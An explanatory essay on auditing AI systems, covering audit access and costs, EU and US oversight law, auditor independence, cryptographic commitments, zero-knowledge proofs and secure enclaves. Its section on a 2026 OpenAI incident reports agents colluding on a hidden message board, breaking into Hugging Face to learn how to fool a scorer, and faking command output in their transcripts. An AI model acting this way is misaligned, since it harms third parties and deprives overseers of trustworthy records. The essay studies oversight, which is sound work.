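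*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it produces evidence about the actual system. Its further claim that the results are certain to match how the system behaves in practice is too strong, because a model that recognises tests may behave differently during them.

Evaluators also need enough time with a model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should give evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels of access, from queries with minimal information to full weights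 with comprehensive information.

*Frontier AI Auditing* roughly estimates the cost of its four levels of assurance. A few weeks of queries, with limited internal information, might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and would miss any deliberate concealment. Several months with staff interviews and partial access to internals might cost $1 million or more, and could catch negligence or cherry-picked test results. Continuous access that could expose most deception might cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, nobody could yet carry out an audit at the highest level.

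### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found in six days on OpenAI's premises. The company gave them:

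- more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left on an unauthorised message board
- about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, including the raw chain of thought
- conversations with nine of its researchers
- about $400,000 worth of free use of its models to analyse all this.

Hugging Face could see its side of the attack but not the reasons for it. The team found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had used the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way, so they were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The team learned this from the agents' written reasoning, which companies usually hide from customers.

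It also found that agents had tampered with the evidence. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the output reads "SPOOFTEST" because a hidden command ran instead. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained fakes like this. The team noticed only small, obvious tests but couldn't rule out subtler fakes. This is a serious problem for holding a firm to account through its logs, since an AI agent may have altered them.

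One remedy is to check two records against each other. The researchers picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. From the matches, they estimated that their transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. OpenAI supplied both records, but faking a thousand long transcripts that agreed with 70,000 messages would have been very hard.

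The team couldn't question the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it. The team also agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether the planned fixes would work. It didn't investigate the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. METR says the period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts came from 7 to 13 July.

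There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

METR took no payment apart from free use of the models. But OpenAI could redact anything non-public except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR says the report notes every redaction that was important to its conclusions. It also says it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of its drafting but not its main claims.

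A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that the report shouldn't be called independent, because METR's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. That goes a little too far, since OpenAI twice invited the team back to fill gaps in the data and the findings are hardly flattering. But the commenter is right that investigators who come by invitation have no power to demand access.

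### Who can insist

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the company's answers to information requests aren't enough to judge whether the company complies with the law. The office can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

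*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request a model's weights, access to the computers that run it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can make the company switch off logging of the inspectors' activity, which helps keep their test questions secret. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in August.

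On paper, these powers go far beyond what METR had, but they might not have covered the main model in the Hugging Face attack. The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes that model as an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. The powers also wouldn't cover the invented lender's formula, because it isn't a general-purpose model. The Act gives national authorities a separate way to obtain the source code of high-risk systems such as credit scoring, but the main duties they would enforce don't apply until December 2027.

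Congress hasn't created anything comparable. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that in July 2026, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits of large AI developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) adds that the requirements would vary with the developer's size. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), a revised version was one of three major proposals by early December. All three would set up evaluations under a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest of the three to what METR's critics want because it would place government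 evaluators inside the companies.

Supporters of private auditing hope for a "competitive market of independent verifiers", as Andrew Freedman of Fathom put it in a statement published by Capitol Releases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so a government team might be quicker and more independent. It also warns that a requirement to pass government tests is only as strong as the agency's capacity to run them. A government team seems the better place to start, provided Congress funds it, because auditors who compete for the companies' business have a reason to be lenient.

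### Whether auditors can be independent and keep secrets

With so few companies to audit, even scrupulous auditors would find it difficult to stay independent. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. A firm whose only clients were five laboratories paying equal fees would get 20 per cent from each, which is above both limits. It would need at least seven such clients to stay under 15 per cent. Brundage et al. suggest a higher limit for AI, but also want research into ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the companies they audit.

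Many of the people who understand these systems best also own shares in the companies that build them. The same group would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would let specialists with a conflict of interest contribute if they disclose it. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contract the expert has had with an AI provider in at least the previous 12 months.

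Security is a more manageable problem. Casper's group describes three kinds of protection:

- Technical: the auditor runs her tests through an interface that can use the weights but won't let her copy them.
- Physical: she works on the company's premises. Nuclear inspectors already do this at facilities around the world.
- Legal: she signs a confidentiality agreement and faces penalties if she breaks it.

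*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) adds that most auditors need only policies and governance records. Only technical specialists would examine the weights, in rooms with no outside network connection and no way to remove data.

None of these protections is perfect. Casper's group warns that an auditor could reconstruct a model's weights from certain other internal numbers, so forbidding auditors to copy the weights isn't enough. But the group also points out that employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, because rival companies regularly try to recruit them. A company that lets hundreds of its staff work with a model can't easily argue that letting three inspectors examine it gives it away. Premise B3 of the secrecy claim is therefore weak for large models.

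It is stronger for the invented lender. An inspector in a secure room could not memorize billions of weights, but she could easily remember 600, 0.625 and −35. The lender would have to rely on her promise not to disclose them, as a company does under a court's protective order, or find a way to convince her without showing her the numbers.

### A sealed formula that anyone can check

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. It fixes a number without revealing it, and the person who sealed it can't swap the number later. Cryptographic systems mostly use whole numbers, so the lender first multiplies its formula by 8:

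8 × score = 4,800 + 5 × (income in thousands) − 280 × (missed payments)

It then mixes each of the three secret numbers with a long random number and publishes the results, which look like gibberish. Without the random number, a rival could run every plausible penalty through the same public calculation until one matched a published result. A computer could try a few thousand in less than a second.

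In 1991 the cryptographer Torben Pedersen described a kind of commitment that people can add together while it is still sealed. With it, the refused applicant can check her own score:

1. The lender publishes commitments to 4,800, 5 and −280 before it accepts any applications.
2. The applicant's software takes the first commitment once, the second 32 times and the third twice, and adds them up. The total is a commitment to 4,800 + 160 − 560.
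3. The lender adds up its random numbers in the same proportions and sends her the total, which opens only this combined commitment.
4. Her software confirms that the commitment contains 4,400, which is 8 × 550.

She now knows that her score came from the sealed formula, but she hasn't seen the three numbers. If every applicant's score passes the same test against the same commitments, the lender used one formula for everyone. The lender has to publish the commitments, or it could send different ones to different people.

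This catches a lie that queries can miss. The woman from the penalised district had an income of 40,000 and one missed payment, so her combined commitment would contain 4,800 + 200 − 280 = 4,720, or 590 points. The lender couldn't open it to show the 550 points it gave her, so she could detect the lie without comparing letters with her cousin.

Adding commitments works only for weighted sums. A zero-knowledge proof extends the idea to other calculations, including neural networks. It must meet three conditions: an honest lender can always convince the checker, a dishonest one almost never can, and the checker learns nothing except that the statement is true. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) and other work define these conditions formally.

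For a neural network, the software breaks the calculation into a huge number of additions and multiplications. The lender commits to the intermediate results before receiving a random challenge, which determines how the checker combines them. Because the lender couldn't have prepared for that challenge, a single false step would almost certainly make the combined result wrong.

### What a valid proof leaves open

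The proof would be just as valid if the formula were unfair. The lender could commit to a fourth number, −320, for applicants from the unpopular district, and the proof would still verify every score. The applicant would at least know that her district was one of the inputs. A lender that gave the district no weight could open that one commitment and show that it contained zero.

A larger model needs a statistical test, such as a proof that approval rates for two groups differ by less than two percentage points on a set of test files. The lender must commit to a model before it sees the files. Otherwise, it can build one that treats those applicants well and others badly. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* aims for a scheme in which any model that passes an audit must have the audited property, even if its owner tries to cheat.

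The proof also does not show that the data are right. If one of the applicant's missed payments is really someone else's, the lender can still prove that her record gives a score of 550. A credit agency could sign the record electronically, but the signature would show only that the record, including the mistake, came from the agency.

The proof shows that a secret formula gave the applicant 550 but doesn't explain why. It can, however, guarantee that an explanation is true. The lender could prove its counterfactual explanation by opening the combination for one missed payment, which contains 4,680, or 585 points. But each extra score it reveals also helps a rival work out the formula. A more elaborate proof could show only that the new score would be at least 580, which gives away much less.

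### From small models to language models

Researchers have built systems for several of these tasks. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes Confidential-PROFITT, which keeps a decision tree and its data secret while proving that the developer trained the tree under fairness constraints. FairProof, which Chhavi Yadav and colleagues published in 2024, certifies for one person at a time that a small neural network would treat people sufficiently similar to that person the same way.

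ZKAudit, also from 2024, covers more of a model's history. The developer commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then ask questions about either, and the developer answers each with a proof. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) lists audits for censorship and copyright among ZKAudit's uses. A copyright holder could learn whether her work was in the training set, which she can't learn from the summaries that California requires. But ZKAudit's image model, MobileNet v2, has only about 3.4 million weights, while Steerling-8B has more than 2,000 times as many.

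Proving that training happened as described is especially slow. A 2024 system called Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a network with 10 million weights. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take more than three months, and each step of training a large language model involves far more computation.

Proving a single answer is much easier. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. If the graphics chip rents for about $2 an hour, each proof costs roughly 50 cents. A service that answers a million requests a day would spend about half a million dollars a day to prove them all.

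The company could commit to all its answers and then prove only 300 that an auditor picks at random, rather than proving every one. If it had used the wrong model for one answer in a hundred, the auditor would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, and the proofs would cost about $150. Spot checks like this seem a realistic use of cryptographic proofs for medium-sized models.

Proving runs of the largest models is still far from practical. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, one run of a model with a trillion weights would take about 19 hours to prove.

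Newer systems are faster or more flexible. Chen, Tang and Kang (2025) explain in *ZKTorch* that earlier tools either handled any model very slowly or worked only for a particular type. Their system accepts many types and is up to six times as fast as an earlier general-purpose tool. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), from October, proves that a language model with committed weights gets a claimed result on a public set of texts. It can also compare the model with an earlier version, so a developer could prove that training had improved it. The developer must reveal the model's architecture.

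### Trusting the chip instead

Secure hardware offers much of this at close to normal speed. Some processors have a protected area, often called a secure enclave, designed so that even the computer's owner can't read or alter what happens inside. The lender loads its model into the enclave. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the program and weights, runs the model, and signs the fingerprint and the score with a key that the manufacturer built in. The applicant's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one the lender published earlier.

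An enclave can also protect both sides of an audit. It runs the auditor's secret test questions on the company's model without revealing the questions to the company or the model's weights to the auditor, so the company can't train its model on the questions and the auditor can't copy the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this on Nvidia chips with software from the non-profit OpenMined, though only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues think both enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs must become more efficient and less cumbersome before companies can rely on them for large models.

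The drawback is that everyone has to trust the chip maker, its factories and the secrecy of its keys. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 worth of equipment to extract such keys from computers with Intel and AMD processors. They could then forge signatures, including some meant to verify Nvidia's chips. The attack requires physical access to the machine, but a firm under audit has that access if it owns the machine.

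Ansari reaches a similar conclusion about 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use. Working commercial technology already exists for most of them, assuming the operator cooperates, but none is adequate against a government that runs the model itself and wants to cheat. The invented lender has far fewer resources than a government, but an auditor could still remove its easiest opportunity to cheat by having the enclave run in a data centre that the lender doesn't control.
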